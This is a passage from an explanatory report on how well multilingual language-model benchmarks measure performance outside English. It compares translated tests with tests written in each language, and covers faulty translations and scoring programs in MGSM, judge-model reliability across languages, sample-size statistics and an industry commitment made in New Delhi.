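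Huang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting only whether the model was right in both languages or wrong in both. Most of these scores were above 75% for Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-V3, but they were lower in languages with little training text and on science questions.

When a test has the same questions in every language, the versions can also be combined. *MuBench* replaced random parts of English questions, such as the answer options, with the same parts in other languages. Small models often did better on these mixtures than their average over single languages, probably because some English remained. Larger models fell further behind their single-language average, so better scores in each language did not mean that they handled mixed text better. Many bilingual people mix languages when they write, and testing each language separately would miss this weakness.

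### Distance from English and training text

Once the same test exists in many languages, researchers can look for what the languages with low scores have in common. Guo and Sasano (2026), in *What Determines Multilingual LLM Performance?*, tested two possible factors, distance from English and the amount of text available for training, on six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used a database of language features to measure how much each language differs from English in sentence structure, sound and word formation. Developers rarely publish how much training text they use in each language, so Guo and Sasano instead counted the pages in each language in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026).

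On MMLU-ProX, the correlation between a language's score and its distance from English in sentence structure ranged from −0.59 to −0.78, depending on the model. The other kinds of distance mattered less. The correlation with the amount of web text ranged from 0.50 to 0.82. Guo and Sasano then combined the two factors:

f(l) = α × 10 × (1 − Syn(l)) + (1 − α) × Res(l)

Syn(l) is the structural distance of language l from English, Res(l) is the logarithm of its number of web pages, and α sets the weight of each factor. The combined measure correlated with MMLU-ProX scores at 0.65 to 0.87. It also helped explain odd cases such as Korean, whose sentence structure is very unlike that of English. When models translated sentences from English into Korean and back, Korean did worse than its amount of web text suggested.

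The combined figures are inflated. Guo and Sasano chose α separately for each model to maximize the correlation, and because α could be 0 or 1, the combined correlation could never be lower than that of either factor alone. They also left out languages with less than 0.1% of web pages, such as Wolof and Yoruba, where the gaps are largest.

Both factors may affect the test as well as the model, which is a harder problem. Translation software also has less text to learn from in small languages, and the expert ratings for MMLU-ProX were lowest in Yoruba and Wolof. Part of the correlation could therefore come from worse questions. Like MEXA, these factors predict which languages a model will do poorly in, but they don't predict which model a Korean company should choose.

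### Questions that stay American

The main objection to translation is that a question about American life is still about American life when translated into Swahili. To measure how common this is in MMLU, Singh and colleagues took 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects and asked 200 annotators whether answering them required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. At least three people reviewed each question, and it received a label if at least half of them chose that label.

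By this standard, 28% of the 2,850 questions were culturally sensitive. Among those with a cultural label, 86.5% concerned Western culture, and nearly three quarters of the Western ones required knowledge of the United States. North America and Europe accounted for 84.9% of the regional labels. One question is about voting behaviour in the United States, and another is about the costs of a "Mom & Pop" business, an American term for a small family firm. The whole Moral Scenarios subject requires judgements by American moral standards.

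The share was 68% in the humanities but only about 3% in science, technology and mathematics. The objection is therefore much weaker for tests of reasoning and code than the overall figure suggests. It is stronger for agent tasks, which are full of places, prices and rules. For example, one GAIA task is about returning bottles for money on a road trip along American highways, which would be a strange request from a user in Korea.

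Cultural questions can still be used to compare languages. A model that knows how Americans vote when asked in English, but not when asked in Swahili, has failed to carry a fact from one language to the other. But few people in Nairobi need that fact, so the test exaggerates how much worse the model is for them, and it also leaves out what they do need.

Singh and colleagues argue that these questions distort rankings too. They ranked 14 models on the full annotated sample and then on each part of it. On the culturally neutral questions, the models' changes in rank added up to an average of 3.7 places per language. On the sensitive questions the total was 7.3, or about half a place per model. Qwen2.5 7B fell three places in Chinese, French, German, Hindi and Spanish. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two strongest models, swapped places in Chinese, Hindi and Swahili but didn't move in the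 other 13 languages with human-checked text.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. The neutral questions make up 72% of the full sample, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the full ranking more closely. The sensitive questions also come mainly from the humanities and social sciences, so a model that is relatively good at mathematics will drop in the ranking on them regardless of what it knows about culture, and the order of the models changed even in English.

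*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) made the same split in translated MMLU for five Nordic and Baltic languages and found very stable model rankings. The 29 models ranged from under 2 billion to over 70 billion parameters, and such a wide range makes stable rankings likely. Together, the two studies suggest that cultural questions rarely change which model is strongest but can reorder models with similar scores.

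### Labelling, removing or replacing cultural questions

Supporters of translation reply that they can deal with the cultural questions. Singh and colleagues label these questions and advise developers to report scores on them separately from scores on the culturally neutral ones. A hospital in Jakarta could then ignore the results on questions about American government and look at the neutral score.

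The *MuBench* team removed such questions instead. GPT-4o checked whether each translated question still suited the target culture, and if a question failed in one language, the team dropped it from all 61 so that every language kept the same items. But GPT-4o flagged only about 2% of the translated MMLU items, because the two teams were looking for different things. A question about US voting has the same correct answer in Thai, so it can pass a check for answers that change with the culture, but human annotators would still label it as American.

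Automatic labelling also misses cases. Thellmann and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 against human labels on a sample of Global-MMLU questions, and it found only 62% of the sensitive ones, compared with 96% for questions that people had written in the target languages. The American assumptions in MMLU are often implicit, which makes them hard to spot.

Kim and colleagues changed the details of the bottle task in their Korean version, so that the driver follows Korean roads, the units are metric and the money comes from a Korean recycling scheme. This makes the task more realistic, but it is no longer identical to the English one. If the Korean scheme is harder to find online, the score falls for reasons unrelated to the model's Korean. The team therefore had reviewers check by hand that the difficulty stayed about the same, which is slower and less exact than comparing translations.

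None of these methods adds topics missing from the English test. For example, removing every question on US law from a Swahili translation doesn't add any on Kenyan law. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that Global-MMLU keeps the original questions and contains no new ones about other cultures.

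## The view that each language needs tests written in it

Supporters of native benchmarks want test questions based on what people ask in their own language rather than on an existing English test. A teacher in Nairobi may want help with the Kenyan syllabus, and a shopkeeper in Busan may want to know how Korean sales tax works. A translated test measures how well a model answers English speakers' questions once they are put into Swahili or Korean, so a high score is weak evidence that the model can help the teacher or the shopkeeper.

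Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, give an example from health. Tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in parts of the West, so a health test translated from English may contain few of the questions that Indian users have about the disease's symptoms and treatment. A translator also couldn't learn from the English test which terms people in India use or how long an answer they like. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project learned both by working with India's community health workers when they built a set of tests called Samiksha.

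The argument for writing tests in each language is strongest for subjects such as law, health and schooling, where the right answer varies from place to place, and much weaker for mathematics and science.

### Collecting local examinations

The cheaper way to build a native benchmark is to collect questions that local schools and other institutions have already written. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) lists several such benchmarks, including ArabicMMLU, KMMLU for Korean and CMMLU for Chinese, which are named after MMLU but use questions from local sources. *INCLUDE* (2024) applies the method to many languages. It tested 15 models and found that their regional knowledge varied significantly from one language to another.

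Local exams are a useful source of test questions because examiners have already decided what a competent person should know, the wording is natural, and multiple-choice papers come with answer keys that a program can use. But past papers are often online, so the answers may be in a model's training data. Exams also cover what institutions teach, which may not be what adults ask chatbots.

Local exams also include questions that don't depend on local knowledge. A chemistry question in a Korean exam has the same answer in any country. To find questions that did depend on local knowledge, Zhang and colleagues picked likely candidates by hand, then had native speakers reject those that didn't. This left 129 questions from *INCLUDE* in Telugu, 75 in Polish and 73 in Japanese. On 75 questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 5 points, which is too large to separate models of similar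 quality.

BLEnD, which Myung and colleagues published in 2024, covers everyday life instead of academic subjects. It uses fixed templates to ask the same kind of question about many places, such as what people eat at a festival, which makes the results easier to compare. However, Zhang and colleagues think templates may not reflect how local knowledge naturally appears in a language. A template also fixes the topics in advance, so something that matters in only one place may never come up.

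### Commissioning experts

The alternative is to pay people to write new questions. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025), the best-documented example, describes a benchmark on Indian culture and daily life. By November 2025, OpenAI considered its own translation of MMLU saturated and complained that most tests outside English either tested translation or used multiple-choice questions. It started with India partly because about a billion people there don't use English as their primary language, and partly because India is ChatGPT's second-largest market.

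OpenAI worked with 261 Indian experts, who wrote and reviewed 2,278 questions in 10 fields, including law and ethics, food, architecture, religion and sport. The experts included a Telugu screenwriter, a Tamil poet, a scholar of Kannada linguistics and a chess grandmaster. The 12 languages include English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English that OpenAI added because so many people mix languages in conversation.

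The expert supplied each question with an ideal answer, a rubric (a list of grading criteria), and an English translation so that outsiders could check the question. Other experts then reviewed the item, and it was corrected until they approved it.

Each criterion in a rubric is worth a number of points that depends on its importance. A grading model checks the answer against the criteria one by one, and the score is:

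score = (points for the criteria that the answer meets) / (points for all the criteria)

Suppose a question about a temple has three criteria: naming the regional style (5 points), explaining the purpose of one part of the building (3 points), and not confusing the style with that of a neighbouring region (2 points). An answer that meets the first and third criteria but gets the purpose wrong scores 7 out of 10. Unlike an answer key, this method can grade open-ended answers. The grading model must still read Odia or Telugu well, although checking for one specific point is easier than judging a whole answer.

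OpenAI also filtered the questions by difficulty. It tested each one on GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-4.5, its strongest models at the time, and some also on GPT-5. It kept only the questions that most of these models failed to answer acceptably. This leaves room for later models to improve but limits what the scores can be used for.

Suppose two companies' models are equally good, each answering 60 of 100 draft questions correctly, and one model's success on a question has no bearing on the other's. If the test's developers delete every question that the first model got right, 40 remain. The first model now scores 0%, while the second gets about 24 of the 40, or 60%. OpenAI's filter was milder, since it removed a question only when a majority of several models answered it correctly. But the bias runs in the same direction, and OpenAI warns that it could put all its models at a disadvantage against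 other companies' models.

OpenAI also warns against comparing scores across languages, because the questions in each one are different. The filter makes this problem worse. If the models handled Hindi well and Odia badly, the filter would have kept only hard questions in Hindi, but also some easy ones in Odia that the models misunderstood. The models could then get similar scores in both languages despite being much better at Hindi.

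OpenAI plans to use IndQA to track progress within a family of models. It reports that its models have improved significantly on Indian languages but still have much room to improve. A comparison that starts with GPT-4o will exaggerate the progress, because GPT-4o's failures helped determine which questions stayed in the test. The safest comparisons are between models that had no part in the filtering, such as comparing Claude's and Gemini's scores in Tamil. Even these comparisons use an average of only 190 questions per language.

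### Separating language from local knowledge

Most native benchmarks require both local knowledge and a language other than English, so a low score in Telugu could mean that a model is bad at Telugu or that it knows little about life in Telugu-speaking India. Exceptions include the English questions in IndQA, which require local knowledge but no other language, and the chemistry question in the Korean exam, which a model can answer without local knowledge if it can read Korean and knows the chemistry.

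Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in June 2026, with 79 models and 13 languages. They gave the models two kinds of question, each in two languages:

| | In English | In the target language |
|---|---|---|
| Culture-neutral questions | MMLU originals | Translations from Global-MMLU |
| Culture-specific questions | Translations by Claude Sonnet 4 | Originals from local sources |

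The 2,058 neutral questions were the same in every language. The 6,093 culture-specific questions came from *INCLUDE*, KMMLU, CMMLU, ArabicMMLU and similar benchmarks for Greek and Hindi. Each culture-specific question began by naming the country, because a question about "the constitution" would otherwise be ambiguous in English. Native speakers rated the English translations, and the team dropped the poor ones.

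To compare the results, the team used the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It treats the chance of a correct answer as depending on the ability of the test-taker, θ, and the difficulty of the question, b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Each model gets a separate ability score, θ, for each of the four combinations in the table. The difficulty b stays the same when a question changes language, so any change in performance counts as a change in ability. This scale is better than percentages for comparing sets of different difficulty, because a rise from 90% to 95% takes a larger improvement in ability than a rise from 50% to 55%.

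The team then calculated three differences:

- Global gap = θ(neutral, target language) − θ(neutral, English)
- Local gap = θ(cultural, target language) − θ(cultural, English)
- Knowledge gap = local gap − global gap

The global gap measures how much worse a model does when working in the target language. Subtracting it from the local gap is meant to leave only the effect of asking about a place in that place's language. The signs are reversed from those of the English gap, so a negative number here means the model did better in English.

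On the neutral questions, every model did better in English than in any of the other 13 languages. The average global gap was −0.79, which means that a model with a 70% chance of answering a question correctly in English has a 51% chance in the target language. Even in French, which has plenty of training text, the gap was −0.37, which lowers that 70% to 62%. Many of the models were small and none reasoned step by step, so the best current models probably lose less. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were among those with the smallest losses.

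The culture-specific questions gave a mixed result. Models did better in Chinese than in English on questions about China, by 0.48 on average, and better in French on questions about France, by 0.42. In most other languages they did slightly worse than in English or about the same. But even there, they lost much less on local questions than on neutral ones:

| Languages, from least to most digital text | Global gap | Local gap | Knowledge gap |
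|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

The knowledge gap was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models retrieve local knowledge more easily in the local language, but that the models' weakness in that language usually hides this advantage. On their account, a model that fails a question about Telugu literature in Telugu often has the knowledge but can't use it, and better training in Telugu would help.

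Results from five models, each trained further in one language, give this view some support. All five did better on local questions in that language than in English. But the knowledge gap grew only for the Greek and Polish models, and it shrank slightly for the Persian and Arabic ones.

Much of this pattern could have a simpler explanation. The neutral questions were originally written in English and the cultural ones in the target language. Models will do better on the original version in both cases if translation in either direction degrades the questions, or if the models saw the originals during training. Either effect makes the knowledge gap positive, even if knowledge is equally accessible in both languages. Dropping bad translations of the cultural questions reduces the first effect but not the second.

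A good check would be to translate culture-neutral questions, such as the chemistry questions in Korean exams, into English. If the models did better on the Korean originals, the knowledge gap would have little to do with culture.

The type of question may also matter, because the neutral questions lean towards science and mathematics, and working through a problem in Telugu may be harder than recalling a fact in it. Subtracting the loss on neutral questions from the loss on local ones would then understate the knowledge gap. The English advantage on neutral questions and the mixed results on local ones are therefore better established than the size of that gap.

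For someone choosing a model, the most useful result is that models gained more than their foreign competitors from being asked in their home country's language. On questions about China, six Chinese models gained an average of 1.07 in log-odds from being asked in Chinese, and the other models gained 0.28. With those gains, a Chinese model and a foreign one that both answered 70% of these questions correctly in English would score about 87% and 76% in Chinese, a difference that an English test would not show. Two models from the United Arab Emirates had a similar advantage in Arabic, and three French models had a smaller one in French.

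These groups are tiny, and each figure compares a model only with itself in English, so the figures don't show that Chinese models know more about China than GPT-5.4 does.

### Objections and replies

Writing tests in each language is expensive. OpenAI needed 261 experts to produce 2,278 questions, while machine translation of an existing question costs cents. OpenAI's questions were also for its second-largest market, and a company may have little commercial reason to do the same for Wolof. Bhatia and colleagues cite a Microsoft Research survey that found many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark.

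Supporters can reply that exams already exist and that checking them is cheap. Zhang and colleagues paid native speakers $15 an hour for about two hours per language, or roughly $30. But their Korean set has 1,000 questions, so two hours would give an annotator about seven seconds for each. Exams are also scarcest in the languages that most need tests. Senegal's schools, for instance, teach mainly in French, so there are few exams in Wolof to collect.

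A second complaint is that scores cannot be compared between languages. *INCLUDE* acknowledges that exams may differ in difficulty between languages, and even within a language when they come from different sources.

The difficulty of comparing scores between tests written separately in each language matters less to a buyer than to a researcher. A bank in Seoul that wants to compare models in Korean can give them all the same questions. Researchers can also measure the gap between English and Korean on questions that Koreans wrote for Koreans, by translating the test into English as Zhang and colleagues did. But someone who wants to know which languages a company has neglected needs comparable scores in all of them, and translated tests are better for that.

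Critics also object that native tests measure knowledge of facts, whereas coding and mathematics tests measure skill. A model with a search engine can look up the date of a festival, and memorizing it doesn't make a model better at writing software. The criticism is fair for the exam-based sets. Zhang and colleagues chose questions about things like history, geography, customs and institutions, and had the models pick an option without looking anything up. They note that open-ended answers might give different results.

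This criticism is weaker when applied to the approach as a whole. OpenAI asked its experts for questions that require reasoning, and a native test could include a payroll calculation under Korean law or a program to repair from a bug report in Korean. Such tasks cost more to produce because they can't be taken from existing exams. Facts also matter to users, since a wrong answer about a filing deadline does harm however well the model reasons.

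Laws and schools differ between countries that share a language, a problem that supporters discuss less. More than 20 countries have Arabic as an official language, but an exam from Cairo covers Egyptian history and institutions. Similarly, someone who uses French in Dakar gains little from questions about France. The largest languages therefore need more than one test each, which raises the cost again.

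None of these replies proves that a buyer would choose a better model with a native test than with an English one. That depends on whether the native test ranks models as local users would.

### The New Delhi commitment

The idea that tests should reflect local languages and conditions gained some official backing at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. On 19 February 2026, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced two voluntary commitments by AI companies, one of which was to share anonymised data on how people use AI. Rediff's *AI Impact Commitments in New Delhi* (2026) quotes him describing the other as "strengthening multilingual and contextual evaluations of AI systems", especially for the Global South. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, adds that the commitments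 recognise the need for evaluations in under-represented languages and cultural contexts.

*The Big Picture* (2026), a summary of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and four Indian developers among the signatories. The consultancy expects companies to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, an international reporting scheme. The summary gives the next summit as the deadline for the data on AI use but mentions no deadline for the evaluations.

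The minister's wording covers cultures and real-world uses as well as languages, so a translated set of American exam questions would satisfy only part of it. But it doesn't specify how many languages a company must test, who should write the questions, or whether anyone outside the company will see the scores. Bhatia and colleagues welcome the commitment as a first step but worry that companies could treat it as a formality. They want companies to publish detailed results and let independent groups run their own tests.

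The Asia Group reports that Anthropic is working on evaluations with three Indian partners, Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI. But the signatories' results tables for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash, all published after the summit, still left out languages other than English.

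## How much of the measured gap comes from faulty translation and scoring

A model may score lower in Swahili than in English because it is worse at Swahili, or because the Swahili test has translation or scoring errors. If such errors cause most of the gap, English scores predict performance in other languages better than translated tests suggest. The best evidence comes from MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems. Developers had used it for years to compare languages when a Google team traced much of the gap to faults in the test.

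### The gap that MGSM seemed to show

For *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022), Shi, Suzgun and colleagues took the first 250 test problems from GSM8K, a set of English math word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They paid professional translators to translate them into Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. The translators were native speakers with at least two years' experience, and they all signed a declaration that they wouldn't use machine translation. A second translator checked a random subset of the translations.

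In 2022, Google's PaLM solved 62.4% of the problems in English, 46.4% in French and 35.2% in Swahili when it wrote its steps in the language of the question. GPT-3 solved 53.6% in English and 0.4% in Telugu.

By 2025 the best models scored above 90% on average, so a few faulty questions could account for most of their remaining errors. Peter and colleagues, including Markus Freitag, who co-wrote the original MGSM paper, tested 11 models on MGSM. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 95.2% in Swahili, but only 80.0% in French. All 11 models did worse in French than in Russian. Models have far more French than Swahili to learn from, so weak French was unlikely to explain the low scores.

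### Faults in the questions

Some of the translations changed the problem. One German translation asked how many girls were in the scouts, when the original asked how many were not. Rounding to the nearest dollar became rounding up, and an orange that cost "5 less" than a watermelon became one that cost "5 times less".

Another problem says that one glass costs $5 but every second glass costs only 60% of the price. The German version says that each additional glass costs 60%. Suppose a customer buys 16 glasses:

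- English: 8 × $5 + 8 × $3 = $64
- German: 1 × $5 + 15 × $3 = $50

A model that correctly reads the German answers 50, but the scoring program marks this wrong because the stored answer is 64. A model that had memorised the English problem could get the point without reading the German properly.

To find mistranslations, Peter and colleagues looked for translated questions that most strong models failed. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate these again, used Gemini to check that the facts were unchanged, and tested whether models could now solve them. If models still failed, they repeated the process or reworded the English original. This method misses errors when models can still infer the intended meaning. One German question had Thursday instead of Tuesday, but most models answered it correctly anyway, and the team found the mistake only by reading the question.

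The English questions also had faults, and the team changed 22 of the 250 (8.8%). One had a stored answer of 95,200, but the question as worded gives about 99,077. Others were ambiguous, including one that asked how many fish two children caught, where the stored answer counted starfish.

### Faults in the scoring

Peter and colleagues had started with a widely used scoring program from Kaggle, a data science website. It finds the word "Answer", or its equivalent in the target language, and takes the last number after it. It deletes commas and treats a full stop as a decimal point, which is right for English. But in French replies, models often used a full stop to separate thousands, so the program turned 2.000 into 2. It would also turn a price of 12,00 into 1200. In Bengali, models often wrote their answers in Bengali numerals, which the program didn't match with the stored answers.

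The team wrote a new program that handles both kinds of separator and converts Bengali numerals. It works because every answer in MGSM is a whole number, and the team warns that other tests would need a different program.

### Scores before and after

These are some of the scores (%) at each stage:

| Model and language | Original test | New scoring program | New program and corrected questions |
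|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, English | 97.6 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| GPT-5, French | 80.0 | 90.0 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5, Japanese | 91.2 | 91.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B, English | 98.4 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2 | 86.4 | 91.2 |
| GPT OSS 20B, English | 97.6 | 98.0 | 99.6 |
| GPT OSS 20B, Swahili | 75.6 | 76.8 | 81.2 |

Correcting the translations and scoring shrank GPT-5's gap between English and French from 17.6 points to 1.2, a difference of three questions. Scoring and translation errors had each caused roughly half of the gap. In Japanese, the whole gap came from faulty translations of the questions. But GPT OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, still had a gap of 18.4 points in Swahili after the corrections, down from 22.0.

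Averaging the English gap over all ten languages shows how much the answer depends on the model:

| Model | Average gap before | Average gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 9.6 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14.0 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.6 | 6.8 |

For the three strongest models, more than nine-tenths of the gap disappeared. For Gemma 3 12B, only about a third did.

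The correction method probably overstates the results of strong models slightly. The team revisited questions that those models got wrong and kept revising them until the models could solve them. This process could have made a Telugu question easier even if it was sound and the models just found it hard. By Gemini's own classification, most of the changes made a question clearer, and the second most common type corrected a wrong value. Still, the models did not cause the errors involving the scouts, the glasses and the French full stops.

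A more important limit, which Peter and colleagues stress, is that MGSM can't show a gap for the strongest models even if one exists, because they now solve nearly every problem in every language. Peter and colleagues expect harder tests might still reveal large gaps. The result therefore shows that GPT-5 can do school arithmetic in Telugu, but not that it can do advanced mathematics as well in Telugu as in English.

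PolyMath, a newer and more difficult multilingual mathematics benchmark, also has faults. *Discovered Problems in PolyMath Dataset*, by a researcher posting as dardem, reports three wrong stored answers in the English version that carried over into the other languages. Such errors lower scores in every language, so they don't create an English gap by themselves.

### How far to trust machine translation

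Although professional translators made these mistakes, Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks* that machine-translated tests can still be useful, at least for simple tasks. They took four benchmarks that already had human translations, on tasks such as choosing the right ending for a story or deciding whether two sentences mean the same, and translated the English into 198 languages with NLLB, an open translation model. Where a language had both human and machine translations, they tested three families of models on each and compared the results.

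The average difference between scores on human-translated and machine-translated tests was small, though the paper gives it as below 1.5 points in one place and about 2.6 in another. The difference was much larger in some languages. The Aya-101 model scored 83% on the story task in human-translated Basque and 75% in machine-translated Basque. On a test of cause and effect in Quechua, XLM-R scored 49% on the human translation, no better than guessing, and 59% on the machine translation.

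For any one model, the languages ranked in a similar order on both versions, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. As with MEXA, that doesn't help a buyer choose between models. The models were also old, and each task offered only two or three options. The result may not apply to mathematics problems, where a single wrong word can change the answer, while a loosely translated story may still have the same best ending.

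Rajaee and colleagues also had Gemma 3 27B look for translation errors, and removed items with more than two major ones. They recommend such filtering, but it narrowed the difference between the human and machine translations in only 12 of 35 cases. It left the difference unchanged in 19 and widened it in 4.

The paper also finds that the low-resource languages in the usual benchmarks tend to be ones that models handle relatively well, so models' average score there overstates how well they do in low-resource languages generally. The overstatement is up to 4 points according to the paper's introduction and up to 8.7 according to its conclusion. The detailed scores show a larger gap for BLOOMz on the story task, where it averaged 79.4% in the low-resource languages that the benchmark covers and 64.5% in the wider set. Aya-101 scored slightly higher in the wider set on two of its three tasks.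 All these scores come from machine-translated text, which was worse in low-resource languages, so poor translation may explain part of the drop.

*Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (Thellmann, Stadler and Färber, 2026) looked directly for errors in EU20, a set of five English benchmarks that the translation service DeepL had translated into 20 European languages. Some faults were mechanical. In HellaSwag, which asks how a passage continues, 327 questions (3.3%) had empty answer options in at least one language.

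To check the wording, three language models marked errors in each translated item, and an error counted if at least two models marked it. By this count, 73% of the translations of ARC, a set of short science questions, had no errors, compared with 57% for GSM8K and 19% for HellaSwag. In GSM8K, the source of MGSM, between 17% and 35% of items had an error of meaning, depending on the language, and most of these errors were major. Translation quality depended more on the type of test than on the language, and longer texts usually scored lower.

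These rates are rough because Thellmann and colleagues did no large-scale human check. A separate program that scores translation quality rated DeepL's version of MMLU above the human-edited one in all five languages they compared, so the program may favour the style of machine translation. A major error also doesn't always change the answer, as the confusion of Tuesday and Thursday shows. But the audit gives good reason to doubt a gap of a few points measured on an unchecked translation.

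Translation can also favour one model over another. In *Déjà Vu*, Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025) took 250 prompts written by people in each of five languages, translated them into another language and back, and compared the answers of two models, Aya Expanse 8B and Gemma 2 9B. On the original prompts, Aya's win rate was 18 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Translation changed that lead, mostly in Aya's favour, by an average of 2 points with Google Translate and 14 points with a larger Aya model as the translator. The researchers suspect that Aya had seen more translated text in training and so handled its oddities better.

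### Varying the problems

Correcting a fixed set of questions doesn't help if models have memorised them. Functional evaluation avoids this problem by generating new versions of each question. A template might ask for the total when someone buys n₁ apples of one colour and n₂ of another. A program fills in the name, colours and numbers, and calculates the answer as n₁ + n₂.

In *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian (2025) used 100 mathematics templates in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic and Yoruba. Google Translate produced the draft translations, and at least two native speakers per language checked them. The researchers generated 50 versions of each problem and tested six open models on a random sample of 500 per language.

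The abstract reports that scores fell from MGSM to the new problems by 24% in English, 17% in French and 18% in Spanish. But in the paper's appendix, the average English score across the six models falls only from 69.1% on MGSM to 68.0% on the new problems, and the French and Spanish averages are slightly higher on the new problems than on MGSM. These results give little sign that memorised questions had inflated the MGSM scores.

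The average gap between English and French was 12.3 points on MGSM and 9.0 on the new problems. The smaller gap fits the evidence of faulty French questions in MGSM, although the prompts for the new problems also included more worked examples. The gap was much larger for Yoruba. Qwen3-8B got 86.8% in English, 59.4% in Hindi and 13.8% in Yoruba, and no model did better in Yoruba. Translation errors are very unlikely to explain a gap of 73 points on text that native speakers had checked.

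Ojewale and colleagues also translated a test of whether models follow instructions that a program can check, such as writing at least 300 words. Qwen3-8B fell from 87.6% in English to 56.6% in Spanish, a surprisingly large drop for a model that was only 3 points worse in Spanish on a reading test. Faulty scoring may explain part of the drop. According to the instructions given to the native speakers, only the prompt of each item differs from the English version. If so, a program checking that a reply ends with a given phrase would still look for the English phrase and reject a correct Spanish one. In Yoruba, the models failed every instruction about how to start or end a reply. This fault would cause such failures, but very weak Yoruba could too.

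### Model judges

Open-ended answers, like those in IndQA, usually need another model to grade them, and that model may be less reliable in some languages than in others.

*MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon et al., 2024) tested 12 judges on pairs of answers in 18 languages, with one answer in each pair known to be better. The judges picked the better answer 68.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy was lower in low-resource languages than in English by 12.8% on questions about features of a language, such as rhyme, and by 18.4% on safety. In mathematics, their accuracy was higher in low-resource languages than in English. Son and colleagues think this is because models' wrong solutions in low-resource languages are often obviously wrong and so easier to reject.

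Judge models then scored the same good and bad reading exercises in 122 languages. In languages with little training text, the scores were closer to the middle of the scale, so good exercises scored too low and bad ones too high. Prometheus 2, an open model built for judging, gave one good exercise 5 out of 5 in English but 1 in Malayalam, with the explanation that the question was unrelated to the passage. It gave a scrambled exercise 1 in English and 5 in Amharic.

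To measure this, Son and colleagues took the difference between the average scores for good and bad exercises in each language, ΔS, and compared it with the largest such difference in any language:

LCI = (1/N) × Σ (ΔSᵢ / ΔS_max)

N is the number of languages. If a judge scores good outputs 4 points above bad ones in English and 2 points above in Amharic, its index for those two languages is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. A perfectly consistent judge gets 1. The commercial judges scored around 0.8 or higher, while the open ones scored around 0.6 or lower.

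A judge like this underrates models that write well in Amharic, so their gap with English looks too large, and overrates models that write poorly, so their gap looks too small. As a result, good and poor models seem closer in Amharic than they are.

All these judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well be better. But a single judge may not work well for every language. Kreutzer and colleagues compared four judges with human preferences in 18 languages. GPT-4o and Command A each agreed most with people in six languages, GPT-4 Turbo in five and Aya Expanse in one. Agreement was low for all four, partly because people often called a tie.

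### Small samples

Even a perfect translation with perfect scoring leaves the luck of which questions are in the test. For a model that solves 80% of 250 problems, the standard error is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 250) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 75% to 85%. Narrowing it to 2 points either side would take about 1,540 problems. Most multilingual tests of written answers have fewer than 500 prompts per language, according to Kreutzer and colleagues.

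Parallel benchmarks have an advantage here. Suppose a model solves 200 of 250 problems in English and 188 in Thai, a gap of 4.8 points. If the two sets of questions were unrelated, the interval for the gap would run from −2.5 to 12.1 points, so there might be no gap at all. But if they are the same questions, only those with different results matter. Say the model solved 20 only in English and 8 only in Thai:

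SE of the gap = √(20 + 8 − (20 − 8)² / 250) / 250 ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 points

The interval now runs from 0.7 to 8.9 points, which is good evidence of a gap but leaves its size very uncertain.

Testing many languages also raises the chance of finding a gap that isn't real. If a model had no real gap in any of ten languages, and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still look significant at the usual 5% level about 40% of the time. Kreutzer and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold when researchers make many comparisons.

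The number of prompts needed also depends on how different the models are. When Kreutzer and colleagues compared Aya Expanse 8B with Qwen2.5 7B, a handful of Hebrew prompts was enough to show that Aya was better, but 300 Chinese prompts weren't enough to show which model was better. Adding prompts would help in cases like the Chinese one, but it wouldn't fix errors from a faulty scoring program, which would misread the same share of French answers in a test of 25,000 problems as in one of 250.

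## Whether models reason less well when the question is not in English

MGSM is too easy to show whether the strongest models reason less well outside English on harder problems.

A reasoning model writes a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. When it gets a question in Swahili, it can fail when understanding the question, working through the steps, or giving the answer in Swahili. An English test fully covers how well the model works through the steps, but it tests understanding and answering only in English.

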